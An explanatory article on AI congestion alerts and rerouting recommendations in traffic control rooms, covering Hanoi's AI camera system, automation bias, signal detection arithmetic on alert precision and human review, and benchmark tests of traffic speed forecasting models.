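# AI congestion alerts and rerouting recommendations for city traffic operators: accuracy, reliance and automation bias

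## What traffic operators do and what the software tells them

A traffic management centre is the control room where a city or highway agency monitors its roads and runs their signs, signals and incident response. Its operators may be police officers, as in Hanoi, or civilian staff, as in many American centres. Along with camera feeds, they use a decision support system, which is software that analyses traffic data and recommends actions. It may detect a queue, forecast one before it forms, raise an alert, or propose a diversion with matching sign messages and signal timings. The operator accepts, changes or rejects the proposal.

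How well AI alerts and rerouting recommendations work depends on how often the software is right and on what operators do when it is wrong. Researchers have studied how people respond to software errors far more in cockpits and air traffic control than in road control rooms, so much of what we can say about road operators is based on comparison with other jobs.

### An operator's shift

Operators spend most of a shift watching a wall of camera pictures, a map coloured by speed and a list of open incidents. When a report comes in from the software, a police call or a patrol on the road, the operator first has to confirm it. She turns a camera to the place, checks which carriageway it is and counts the blocked lanes. If the incident is real, she opens a record and decides how to respond. *Applying Predictive Analytics (PA) to the Real-Time Management and Operation* (2024), a set of slides from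 the US Federal Highway Administration, lists posting messages for travellers, calling out response units and changing signals among the routine actions. She may also change the ramp metering, the traffic lights on slip roads, so that vehicles join the main road more slowly. If diverted traffic will end up on a neighbouring authority's streets, she needs to call that authority. She logs all these actions and has to undo them once the road is clear, because drivers soon stop believing signs that warn of lane closures they can't see.

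Vietnam News' *Hà Nội turns to AI and data to tackle traffic congestion* (2026) describes much the same routine in Hanoi, where the monitoring system runs 24 hours a day and the traffic police control the signals at 564 junctions. Lieutenant Colonel Bùi Thị Thơm said officers use the live pictures to find where vehicles are piling up, judge how bad the jam is and work out a possible cause. They then adjust signals, reroute vehicles or send people to the scene. For the holidays at the end of April and the start of May, the unit prepared operating scenarios in advance and kept continuous shifts, according to Lao Động's *AI cameras "scan" every car line 24/24*.

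Traffic officers do more than manage congestion. From 16 to 29 September 2026, the Hanoi system also flagged 7,813 traffic violations, about 560 a day, and the division supplied footage to other police units 34 times. Officers in such a control room have to divide their attention between congestion alerts and other work.

### One breakdown, from sensor to driver

The Federal Highway Administration's *Decision Support for Traffic Management Systems* (2021) divides traffic management into four stages: monitor, calculate and predict, propose, and select and implement. The hypothetical example below uses illustrative round numbers to show what passes from each stage to the next. At ten past five on a weekday afternoon, a lorry breaks down on a three-lane urban expressway and blocks two lanes.

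Detectors in the road, or cameras that count vehicles, measure flow and speed at fixed points. When a lorry obstructs the road, speed collapses at the detector upstream while the next one downstream shows light, fast traffic, and the software infers a blockage between the two. A detector that stops sending data leaves a visible gap, but a stuck one is worse because it keeps repeating its last good reading and the map stays green. The software can also put a real event in the wrong place. If someone entered the wrong heading for a camera on the map, the lorry appears on the opposite carriageway and the patrol sets off in the wrong direction.

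The software then forecasts congestion, estimating speed, flow or queue length at a stated place and a stated time ahead. For example, if 4,500 vehicles an hour arrive and the one open lane passes 1,500, the queue grows by 3,000 vehicles an hour, or 50 a minute. If they stand three abreast and each takes up 8 metres of road, the queue lengthens by about 130 metres a minute, reaching 2 kilometres after a quarter of an hour and 4 kilometres after half an hour.

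The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on how long the lorry will stay there, which is hard to predict. Maryland's highway programme uses regression to predict incident duration in 30-minute bins, along with the likely queue length, according to Federal Highway Administration slides from March 2024. In the invented case, the queue would differ by 4 kilometres between the two ends of a single bin. According to the same slides, most real-time prediction for incident management was at the research or proof-of-concept stage, and models had yet to match expert judgement on an incident's severity, duration or network-wide impact. Forecasts also rely on data from similar times of day in the past, so a concert or a burst water main can make them badly wrong.

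The software raises an alert when the measured or predicted queue passes a threshold. A lower threshold detects real congestion sooner but also produces more false alerts. The theory of alerts deals with how often an alert must be correct to be worth acting on.

The software then proposes a response plan, which is a set of coordinated actions. According to the Federal Highway Administration's 2021 report, a plan usually changes signal timings, sign messages, ramp metering rates and lane control signs, and may send out patrols. The simplest way to choose a plan is with a look-up table. In the report's example for signals on a diversion route, the software uses the junction number, time of day, type of day, current congestion level and detour direction to look up the number of a stored timing plan. Three times of day, two types of day, four congestion bands and four directions make 96 entries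 for each junction, which somebody has to fill in and keep up to date.

Other systems use more elaborate methods. One in Florida uses predefined rules to determine when a plan should start, change or end. Machine-learning tools look for patterns in past traffic, and simulation models estimate travel times with and without a given action so that the operator can compare them.

Any of these methods can produce an unsuitable plan from a correct forecast. The look-up table just described has no column for roadworks, so it gives the same plan number even when the diversion route is dug up. The cause of a jam also matters. In Tuoi Tre News' *Beyond traffic predictions* (2026), Pham Viet Hung of RMIT University Vietnam argues that knowing where jams will occur is not enough for a city that does not understand why they happen. A queue may look the same on the map whether a broken-down lorry or a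 badly timed signal caused it, but the first needs a tow truck and the second needs new timings.

The operator now has a camera picture and a proposed plan, and must decide quickly whether to approve the plan because each minute of checking adds another 130 metres to the queue. She can approve a bad plan without looking, or delay a good one by checking it for too long.

The operator can't control driver compliance, the share of drivers who follow a diversion or sign, but the plan's effect depends on it. If 20 per cent of the 4,500 vehicles an hour leave at the signed exit, 900 vehicles an hour turn into the parallel street. If that street has room for only 600 more, a second queue starts there. If 5 per cent leave, the street has ample room for them, but traffic on the expressway barely changes. Whoever designs the plan therefore has to guess the compliance rate beforehand, and a plan that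 suits the guessed rate can fail at a different one.

### How much authority the software has

Control rooms differ in how much of this chain they hand over to the software. Most systems fit one of four degrees of authority, which the table illustrates using the lorry.

| Degree of authority | What the software does | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| It informs | Marks the queue on the map and raises an alert | Working out a response and carrying it out |
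| It recommends one plan | Presents a diversion with sign messages and signal timings | Accepting, changing or rejecting the plan |
| It acts unless vetoed | Shows the same plan with a countdown, and starts it at zero | Stopping a bad plan in time |
| It acts alone | Changes signs and signals at once | Noticing a bad result and taking back control |

When software acts unless vetoed, instead of only recommending, a plan goes ahead if the operator does nothing, although the change looks small on a screen. An operator who is on the phone to the ambulance service when a bad plan appears may not be free to veto it, whereas a system that needed her approval would hold every plan, including good ones, until she responded.

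Few American agencies had fully automated the last stage, the selection and execution of plans, when the Federal Highway Administration reviewed their practice in 2021. Those that had done so automated it as their confidence in the calculations grew. The administration advised agencies to base any such step on the experience of the operations staff and the capabilities of the system as well as on written policy. A centre can also automate different tasks to different degrees, for example by letting software retime signals unaided while requiring a person to approve a diversion.

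### Hanoi's command centre

Hanoi's police opened the first phase of the city's AI camera system in December 2025, with 1,837 cameras covering 195 key junctions. The second phase added 2,460 cameras from 1 July 2026, of which 960 measure vehicle flow, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Hanoi police to deploy 2,460 AI cameras to boost security* (2026). It also included 36 roadside screens, due to start on 15 July. According to Vietnam News' *Hà Nội expands smart traffic system with 36 LED displays* (2026), these show congestion at the junctions ahead and suggest other routes at peak hours, while an AI platform at the command centre processes the camera data.

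Accounts differ on how much forecasting was running that month. On 30 June, Tuoi Tre News listed AI-based congestion forecasting among the features of the second phase. Two weeks later, Vietnam News reported police as saying that the growing dataset would support forecasts and early congestion alerts. By 21 July, Báo Xây dựng's *AI cảnh báo ùn tắc, gợi ý lộ trình thay thế* (2026) was reporting in its headline that the AI warns of congestion and suggests alternative routes, and it listed the system's measurements as flow, vehicle speed and the length of queues at red lights. Forecasting may have come into service in between, or the outlets may not all distinguish it from detecting a queue that has already formed, which is much easier.

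Hanoi gives its traffic software more authority over some tasks than others. Signal control is the most automated. Tô, in *Changing awareness of traffic participation thanks to AI*, describes lights that adjust automatically to the traffic volume measured at each junction instead of following fixed cycles, as they used to. For accidents and jams, the cameras alert the centre and officers then coordinate with local forces, according to Dân trí's *Camera AI hỗ trợ giải quyết tai nạn, điểm ùn ứ* (2026). Roadside screens also show suggested routes, but Vietnam News, in its July article on the screens, does not report whether an officer approves each route first, so a wrong suggestion may reach drivers unchecked.

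The police say adaptive signal timing at the 195 junctions raised traffic capacity by 4 to 18 per cent, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Hanoï poursuit le déploiement de son réseau de caméras intelligentes* (2026). The evidence for this is weak. The Ministry of Construction's *Hà Nội’s AI traffic cameras detect over 1,000 violations in first week* gives the same range and compares vehicle counts on 12 December, before the system started, with counts at the same hours on 19 December. The comparison as described includes no junctions without adaptive timing, so it cannot show whether more vehicles got through because the signals worked better or because more people drove that day. The figure also does not measure whether the congestion alerts are accurate or what officers do with them.

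### Relying on it too much, and too little

Reliance means acting on a system's output, or taking the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output instead of checking the evidence oneself. For example, an operator shows automation bias when she accepts that a bridge is green on the map without looking at the picture from a working camera pointed at it.

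Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. One is a commission error, which is following a wrong recommendation, such as approving a diversion into a street that the police have closed. Simulator experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the 1990s provide direct evidence of this error in road traffic control. Operators had to review and approve sets of sign messages that a computer had composed, and Sobhi and Kelly reported in *ATMS Human Factors Experiments Produce Design Guidelines* that the operators rarely found the subtle errors.

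An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it. An officer in Hanoi could easily make one by taking a lack of alerts to mean that traffic is flowing throughout the city, because the cameras leave many roads uncovered. According to Lecourrier.vn, police there said the first 1,837 cameras met about 35 per cent of the city's traffic management needs, and the enlarged network just over half.

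An operator can also trust a good system too little. Suppose one faulty detector produces false alerts all week. By Friday the operator is closing every alert unread, including those from working detectors, and she learns about the lorry from a police call eight minutes late. The queue grows at 130 metres a minute, so the delay adds about a kilometre. This is not a commission error, so a review that looked only for wrongly approved plans would miss it.

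The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. For example, an operator might accept a diversion after checking the camera, then reject the same diversion the next day because the camera shows water across the road. Counting how often operators agree with the software does not measure appropriate reliance. Suppose 90 of 100 recommended plans are good. An operator who rejects ten at random has a 90% acceptance rate, which matches the system's reliability, but on average she rejects nine good plans and accepts nine of the ten bad ones. To score her decisions, an evaluator has to know which plans were good.

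Unaided judgement can also be biased. The Federal Highway Administration's 2021 report cites research in which decision tools reduced the influence of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and led people to consider alternatives. According to the same research, people who rely too heavily on such tools may discount their own intuition and experience.

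## Theory: when to follow an alert, and why people follow too readily

An operator has to decide whether to follow or override the software before she knows whether it is right. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, is a mathematical account of such decisions. Together with some basic probability, it shows when an alert is worth acting on and when human review makes the result better or worse. The mathematics applies to traffic control rooms, but researchers have mostly measured human checking in other tasks, such as comparing faces or spotting lies.

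### Hits, misses and false alarms

Congestion-alert software might score a stretch of road every five minutes for how closely its traffic resembles the start of a jam. Scores tend to be higher when congestion is beginning, but they overlap with the scores of ordinary traffic, because a few slow lorries in a row can look like the head of a queue. The software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. If congestion is beginning, an alert is a hit and no alert is a miss. If it isn't, an alert is a false alarm and no alert is a correct rejection.

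Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the detector distinguishes congestion from no congestion. It is the distance between the average score with congestion and the average score without it, in standard deviations. Better sensors or a better model raise d′. Moving the threshold does not change d′ and only trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse.

If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, d′ is the hit rate's position on the standard normal curve minus the false-alarm rate's position. For a detector that catches 90 per cent of onsets and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the positions are 1.28 and −2.33, so d′ is about 3.6, which is very good. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), untrained volunteers who judged whether two photographs showed the same person had a d′ between 1.2 and 1.8.

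### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alerts

Now suppose the same detector checks 500 road links across a whole city every five minutes for 16 hours a day. That makes 96,000 checks a day, and congestion begins in 0.1 per cent of them.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion begins | 86 | 10 | 96 |
| Congestion does not begin | 959 | 94,945 | 95,904 |
| Total | 1,045 | 94,955 | 96,000 |

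Precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be true, is 86 out of 1,045, or about 8 per cent. The software still gives the right answer on 99 per cent of its checks that day, so a supplier could accurately quote that figure while an operator complains that most alerts are false.

Writing b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, precision is

bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

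Before any alert, the odds that congestion is beginning on a given link are 1 to 999. An alert is 90 times as likely with congestion as without it (90 per cent against 1 per cent), so it multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 11. For half of alerts to be right at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) identified the same problem in cars. Imminent collisions are so rare that most warnings are false, even if the system is sensitive and rarely gives a warning during uneventful driving, and drivers dislike false warnings.

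A traffic agency can raise the threshold instead of buying a better detector. With d′ unchanged at 3.6, a threshold strict enough to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent lowers the hit rate to about 70 per cent. The day's alerts then fall to about 67 true and 96 false, and precision rises to 41 per cent, but the software misses 29 onsets instead of 10.

Real alerts can come in groups. One jam can trigger alerts on several neighbouring links, and a faulty detector produces false alerts in long runs, so an operator may be able to dismiss many of them together. Measuring how often alerts prove false in working control rooms requires alarm records.

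The system is wrong much less often when it is silent than when it issues an alert. In the first version of the example, congestion is beginning in only about 1 in 9,900 of the silent checks. An operator who looked at a camera for ten seconds each time would need about 27 hours to find one missed onset. She can therefore sensibly doubt every alert without checking the cameras in nearly all of the silent periods. She will learn of most missed onsets from a phone call or a patrol. The figure holds only where the detectors work, and on a road without coverage, the lack of an alert gives her no information about congestion.

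Following alerts and trusting that no alert means no congestion are therefore separate habits, and an operator can do one too readily without doing the same with the other. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person who has her own evidence should ideally apply a stricter criterion when there is no alert than when there is one. For example, a short line of brake lights in a blurred camera picture might be enough to confirm congestion on a link with an alert, but she should require a standing queue on a link without one.

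### When to divert, and when to look first

Suppose an operator believes that congestion is beginning with probability p, and that the only question is whether to divert traffic. Let B be the net benefit of a diversion that is needed and C the cost of one that isn't, both compared with doing nothing. On average, diverting gains pB and loses (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

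p > C / (B + C)

If a needed diversion saves 300 vehicle-hours of delay and a needless one wastes 100, the operator should divert when the probability that a diversion is needed exceeds 25 per cent. At 8 per cent precision, diverting on every alert would add an average of 68 vehicle-hours of delay per alert. At 41 per cent precision, it would reduce delay on average. The agency's choice of alert threshold therefore helps determine whether an alert alone is enough reason to divert or only a reason to investigate further.

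*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the rule in another form. Evidence justifies action when it is at least β times as likely with the event as without it, where β is the odds against the event multiplied by the ratio of the two costs. Here β is 999 × 100/300, or 333, so an alert that multiplies the odds by 90 does not justify action by itself.

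The operator can usually check a camera before deciding. Let L be the benefit lost to delay while she checks, and t the value of her time in the same units. If the camera shows for certain whether the alert is correct, checking is worth p(B − L) − t on average. Checking is better than diverting at once when (1 − p)C is greater than pL + t, and better than ignoring the alert when p(B − L) is greater than t.

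Suppose a check takes two minutes, which reduces the benefit of diverting traffic by 20 vehicle-hours, and the operator's time is valued at 1 vehicle-hour. Checking is then the best choice for any probability between about 0.4 and 82 per cent, which includes both the 8 per cent alert and the 41 per cent one. If the camera is broken and a patrol needs 20 minutes to reach the place, the delay reduces the benefit by 200 vehicle-hours and the upper limit drops to 33 per cent. She should still wait for the patrol before acting on the 8 per cent alert, but with the 41 per cent alert she should divert traffic immediately and cancel the diversion if the patrol finds nothing.

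The weak point of this calculation is t. About a thousand alerts in 16 hours is roughly 65 an hour. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 130 minutes per hour, which would occupy more than two people full-time. Each check takes time from another alert, so considering alerts one at a time greatly understates the burden of checking. At the stricter threshold there are about ten alerts an hour, which one person can check in 20 minutes.

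### When a reviewer improves on the software

Camera footage does not always settle whether an alert is correct. Reviewers misread images, and they reject good recommendations as well as bad ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the review as a second signal detection problem, in which the reviewer tries to detect wrong outputs from the system. A hit is an error that the reviewer catches, and a false alarm is a correct output that she overrides.

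Let r be the system's reliability, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and o the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The final decision is correct in two ways. Either the system was right and she left it alone, or it was wrong and she corrected it. Joint accuracy is therefore

r(1 − o) + (1 − r)d

Without a reviewer, accuracy is r, the share of the system's outputs that are correct. If a reviewer rejects wrong outputs with probability d and correct ones with probability o, review raises accuracy only when (1 − r)d > ro, or d/o > r/(1 − r). For a system that is right 81 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than about 4.3 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. At 95 per cent, the ratio has to exceed 19.

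Some reviewers whose performance has been measured fall near the lower of these requirements. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings, a ratio of 4.4. The table applies those two rates to systems of different reliability and assumes that each disagreement changes the outcome.

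| Accuracy of the system alone | Ratio d/o needed | Accuracy with this reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 4.3 | 81.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 85.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 87.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 89.5% |

The reviewer adds almost nothing at 81 per cent and does increasing harm above it. Even these figures may still overstate her ability to correct errors. The experts in *EduPanel* revised their own ratings in only 21 per cent of cases with a planted error and 17 per cent of cases without one, so they often noticed a problem but changed nothing.

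Human review also lowered accuracy in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). People judging whether statements were truthful or deceptive were right 76 per cent of the time, with advice from a model that was right 90 per cent of the time. By the formula, they must have overturned between 16 and 27 per cent of the model's correct verdicts, depending on how many of its errors they caught. People are poor at detecting lies, so this is close to a worst case for human review. Traffic operators can spot a lorry on a camera much more reliably. The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that collaboration tends to help where people outperform the AI and to hurt where the AI outperforms them.

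The table also holds d fixed as the system improves, which is probably optimistic. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 people pairs of photographs that commercial face recognition algorithms had wrongly matched, without telling them what the algorithm had decided. Reviewers accepted under 10 per cent of the false matches made at a lenient security setting, but over 20 per cent of those made at a strict one. The algorithm makes fewer errors at the strict setting, but reviewers accepted more of them because the remaining false matches were between people who look alike. At that setting, the rate also varied nearly twofold between four algorithms of similar accuracy. The reviewers recognised only 67 per cent of true matches, although the researchers had picked hard pairs, and three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different".

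Something similar could happen in traffic control, though these studies did not test it. Operators can see a crude forecasting model's mistakes on camera. A better model would mostly make mistakes in situations that also look ambiguous on camera.

A second opinion can still help. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best that a person and an alert can do together if the person gives each source its proper weight. When both have a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. When the alert has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, the pair reaches 2.06, so the person adds very little. If the person trusts the alert less than it deserves, the pair does worse than the alert alone. In their model, when the person and the alert differ greatly in ability, the pair does better than the better of the two alone only within a small range of trust.

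Their calculation assumes that the person's information is independent of the alert's, given what is really happening on the road. A camera comes close to meeting that condition when the alert comes from detectors in the road. The coloured speed map doesn't, because it uses the same detectors as the alert software. A stuck detector will make both the alert and the map wrong, so an operator can't verify the alert by looking at the map.

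The accuracy formula also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If approving a bad diversion does five times the harm of rejecting a good one, the ratio needed at 95 per cent reliability falls from 19 to 3.8, and the experts' 4.4 is enough. An agency that requires human approval for diversions but lets software retime signals without it may be judging that bad diversions do more harm than missed good ones, whether or not anybody has done the calculation. It should then count the time lost to reviewing good plans as a disadvantage of requiring approval.

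### Measuring appropriate reliance

An evaluator needs separate values for d and o to use the formula, but many studies have used measures that are easier to collect. For *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and kept 22 of 729 search results. They excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind, because none of these measures shows whether people followed the advice when they should have.

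They also warn against using trust as a stand-in for reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers commonly measure with questionnaires, and reliance is what a person does. An operator may distrust a forecast and follow it anyway because three other incidents are open. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers still disagree on which behavioural measure to use, and that only 2 of the 22 studies tested experienced users, while the other 20 tested novices.

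*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own choice. This excludes cases where the operator would have chosen the same plan unaided, which reveal little about reliance. Suppose an operator would have chosen the software's plan unaided in 80 of 100 cases, and she follows the software in 15 of the other 20. She has accepted 95 per cent of its plans, but her reliance is 75 per cent.

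Like the acceptance rate, that figure doesn't show whether her reliance was appropriate. If the software was right in 15 of the 20 disagreements and she followed it only in those 15, she made no mistakes. If she chose at random which 15 to follow, she would get 12.5 of the 20 right on average, fewer than the 15 she would get by always following the software. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers have often measured responses to good advice and to bad advice separately.

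Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people for an initial judgement before showing them advice. This order shows whether the advice changed people's minds, and in which direction. But it also makes people think before they see the advice, which a control-room alert does not, so the results may understate how readily operators follow alerts.

An agency could test its own operators by planting errors in a drill, but the scores are unstable when there are few errors. An operator who catches all four planted errors has a hit rate of 100 per cent and an infinite d′. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number planted, which gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90 per cent. It also advises pooling results over several tests. The drill has to include correct plans too, or an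 operator could get full marks by rejecting every plan.

### Why people follow too readily

People sometimes give alerts too little weight. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which participants shifted their criterion less than they should have when an alert appeared. In one early experiment, people listened for a faint sound with the help of a visual cue that was sometimes wrong. They mostly underused the cue, but when it was highly valid, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound alone was still the better guide.

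The best-known account of automation bias also centres on attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated task. Earlier writers had usually treated the two separately. The review found that complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. For example, an operator on the phone to the ambulance service attends to the call because the software appears to be monitoring the road.

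Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias and complacency depend on similar processes of attention. This would explain omission errors, where an operator stops looking at roads without alerts, and commission errors, where she approves a diversion without looking at the camera or without taking in what it shows. If they are right, errors should increase as the control room gets busier.

PIARC's *Automation and Human Factors*, a page in the World Road Association's guide for road network operators, adds that people also perform badly when they have too little to do. An operator who has only watched the software for hours may have lost track of what is happening on the network, and so may not know how to respond even to a correct alert. The two accounts suggest different times of risk, rush hour and quiet nights, and both could be right.

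People may also follow alerts too readily because it saves effort. To check a plan, an operator has to find a camera, turn it and compare the picture with the plan, while accepting the plan takes one click. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with the task when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more noticeable. On this view, people review shallowly because the consequences feel remote. Shallow review should become less common if the right camera picture opens beside the alert.

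An operator may also follow an alert out of deference, even after looking at the evidence. A faster camera would not help her much, because she has already seen the road. She sees that it is clear, reads that the software has found a queue, and assumes the software has data she lacks. Sometimes it does, since a detector may have picked up a slowdown beyond the camera's view. Raees and Papangelis list belief in a system's superiority among the reasons for over-reliance.

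A researcher can tell these explanations apart only by recording what people looked at as well as what they decided. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, did this with AI reviewers that checked short business briefs against company filings. The reviewers let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs when told that 3 per cent of the briefs were wrong, and in none when told the true rate, 30 per cent. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, so reviewers missed errors only when they had not looked up such a line. The same method would work on operators if the control room logs their camera use, although the experiment itself is not evidence about people.

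The last common explanation is diffusion of responsibility. The operator treats the software as a colleague who has already checked, while the software's designers count on the operator to catch its errors. A supervisor who signs off the log may assume that both have done their part. Adding a second person may not solve this, because Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as in individuals. Experience alone does not prevent it either, since it also affects experts.

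### When following without checking is rational

Accepting recommendations unchecked may be sensible, although all four explanations treat it as a failing. If software is right 95 per cent of the time and a typical reviewer does more harm than good at that level of accuracy, an operator who approves all its recommendations gets better results than one who reviews them carefully. She will sometimes approve a bad plan, but one bad outcome doesn't show that her policy was wrong.

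Lijo's model quantifies the objection. It assumes that a worker searches steadily and takes κ minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Repairing the error takes R minutes, and missing it loses c minutes later. Checking then saves time on average only if the error rate is above κ/(c − R). If κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, that threshold is about 0.85 per cent. At a 5 per cent error rate, the same worker should spend nearly nine minutes on each check.

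The objection therefore holds when a system is very reliable and its mistakes do little harm. It is weaker in a control room, partly because reliability there is an average over very different situations. Suppose roadworks affect one plan in ten, and the software gets half of those plans right and all the others. Its overall reliability is 95 per cent. A reviewer who catches and corrects 80 per cent of errors but wrongly overrides 10 per cent of good plans would lower accuracy to 89.5 per cent by reviewing everything. She would raise it to 98.5 per cent by reviewing only the plans affected by roadworks, so it is rational for her to accept most plans unchecked, but not all of them.

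An operator who follows an alert without checking it saves a few minutes, but drivers bear the consequences if the diversion is bad. Skipping the check can therefore be rational for the operator even though it may be a poor policy for the agency.

Models of how people should monitor automation do not settle the matter. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated a penalty for how participants in a flight simulation divided their attention between an automated task and several manual ones. The best division did not depend on the automation's reliability. Yet participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty, which counts against the idea that they had adapted well. *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018), from a University of Birmingham group that also ran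 experiments on simulated traffic control, modelled how people search for information before deciding and concluded that it makes sense to adapt their strategy to the information's reliability. The results are compatible because the flight model concerns how often to look at an automated task, while the Birmingham model concerns what to do with a recommendation.

An operator can rationally follow unchecked advice only if she has good evidence that it is reliable, which takes time to collect. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below Lijo's 0.85 per cent, somebody has to check 352 outputs in a row and find no errors. In a control room that handles four diversion plans a day, that would take almost three months, and the count would have to start again if an update changed how the software chooses plans. Overestimating the system's reliability is also worse than underestimating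 it. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the system makes a tenth of its actual number of errors loses up to 33.5 minutes per task on average, counting the time lost to errors that the worker misses, while one who believes it makes ten times the actual number loses 7 minutes.

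## Tests of congestion forecasts on recorded traffic data

Testing congestion forecasts on recorded traffic is the least expensive way to measure their reliability. Researchers train a model on part of an archive of traffic readings, use it to forecast the rest, and compare the forecasts with what happened. Bad forecasts in these tests don't delay anyone, and other researchers can repeat the tests on the same data.

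### How a model produces a forecast

Models can use probe data as well as readings from fixed detectors. Probe data are the positions that phones and vehicles send as they move, and they also cover roads without detectors. According to *Choosing Models for Network-Wide Freeway Speed Nowcasting and Forecasting* (Tu, Li and Mirzaei, 2026), many agencies buy probe data in historical batches and have no live feed. These agencies can train a model on probe data but have to use detector readings to make forecasts.

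The model also needs information about which places affect each other. Two detectors on opposite carriageways may be 20 metres apart and show unrelated speeds, while a queue can spread to a detector a mile upstream within 15 minutes. Many forecasting models therefore represent the road network as a graph, with detectors as points and weighted connections between them.

Researchers still compare other models with the diffusion convolutional recurrent neural network (DCRNN), an early graph model. In *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2017) built its graph from the road distance d between each pair of detectors. Pairs within a cut-off distance get the weight exp(−d²/σ²), where σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance, and the rest get zero. If σ is one mile, the formula gives a weight of 0.78 at half a mile, 0.37 at one mile and 0.02 at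 two miles.

The model then blends each detector's reading with those nearby. Suppose a detector reads 60 mph, while two others, half a mile and a mile downstream, read 20 and 50 mph. Their weights are 1, 0.78 and 0.37 respectively. Dividing each weight by the total gives 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17, so the weighted average speed is 44 mph. The average is low because of a queue that has not yet reached the first detector. The model calculates another average from the detectors upstream, then repeats both calculations to include detectors further away. Training sets how much each average counts towards the forecast.

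Next, the model processes the recent readings in order and keeps a running summary for each detector. The new summary is u times the old one plus (1 − u) times a candidate based on the latest readings, where u is between 0 and 1. The model recalculates u at each step, so it can keep most of the old summary while traffic is steady and replace it after a sudden slowdown.

The last part of the model uses the summaries to forecast traffic five minutes ahead. It then treats that forecast as a new reading to forecast ten minutes ahead, and continues in five-minute steps. The 60-minute forecast is the twelfth, so errors in the previous eleven can affect it. To prepare the model for this, Li and colleagues gradually replaced true readings with the model's own forecasts during training.

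### The Los Angeles and Bay Area test sets

Li and colleagues tested DCRNN on two archives of Californian highway speeds, which later became standard test sets. METR-LA has readings from 207 detectors in Los Angeles County from March to June 2012. PEMS-BAY has readings from 325 detectors in the San Francisco Bay Area from January to May 2017. They used 70 per cent of each archive for training, 10 per cent for choosing settings and 20 per cent for testing.

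The usual score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between forecast and actual speed, whether the forecast was too high or too low. The table gives it in miles per hour.

| Forecast | Los Angeles, 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | Bay Area, 15 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| ARIMA | 3.99 | 5.15 | 6.90 | 1.62 | 2.33 | 3.38 |
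| DCRNN | 2.77 | 3.15 | 3.60 | 1.38 | 1.74 | 2.07 |

The historical average is the typical speed for the time in question, so its error does not depend on the horizon. ARIMA, a standard statistical method, extrapolates from recent readings. It does worse than the historical average an hour ahead in both places, because by then the time of day predicts traffic better than the current speed does. DCRNN does best throughout, but its advantage also shrinks. In Los Angeles, its error is 33 per cent lower than that of the historical average at 15 minutes and 13 per cent lower at 60 minutes.

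Both test sets contain only speeds recorded on highways, but officers in Hanoi mostly deal with signalled junctions. Tu and colleagues caution that traffic may behave differently on city streets, which have signals and many more intersections, than on the freeways in their test.

### Recent models against simple ones

Researchers have since published many models that are more elaborate. Tu and colleagues, who work for the regional council of governments in north central Texas, compared 18 methods to find out which an agency should use. They tested the methods on the freeways around Dallas and Fort Worth, where 643 of the 4,127 stretches of road, or links, have a detector. They used hourly average speeds and scored the methods mainly by root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight because it squares each error before averaging.

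On links with a detector, repeating the latest speed as the forecast for an hour ahead gave an error of 7.67 mph, compared with 6.08 mph for the historical average and 5.08 to 5.22 mph for the graph models. On links without a detector, the best models reduced the historical average's error by only 6 per cent, from 5.24 to 4.92 mph.

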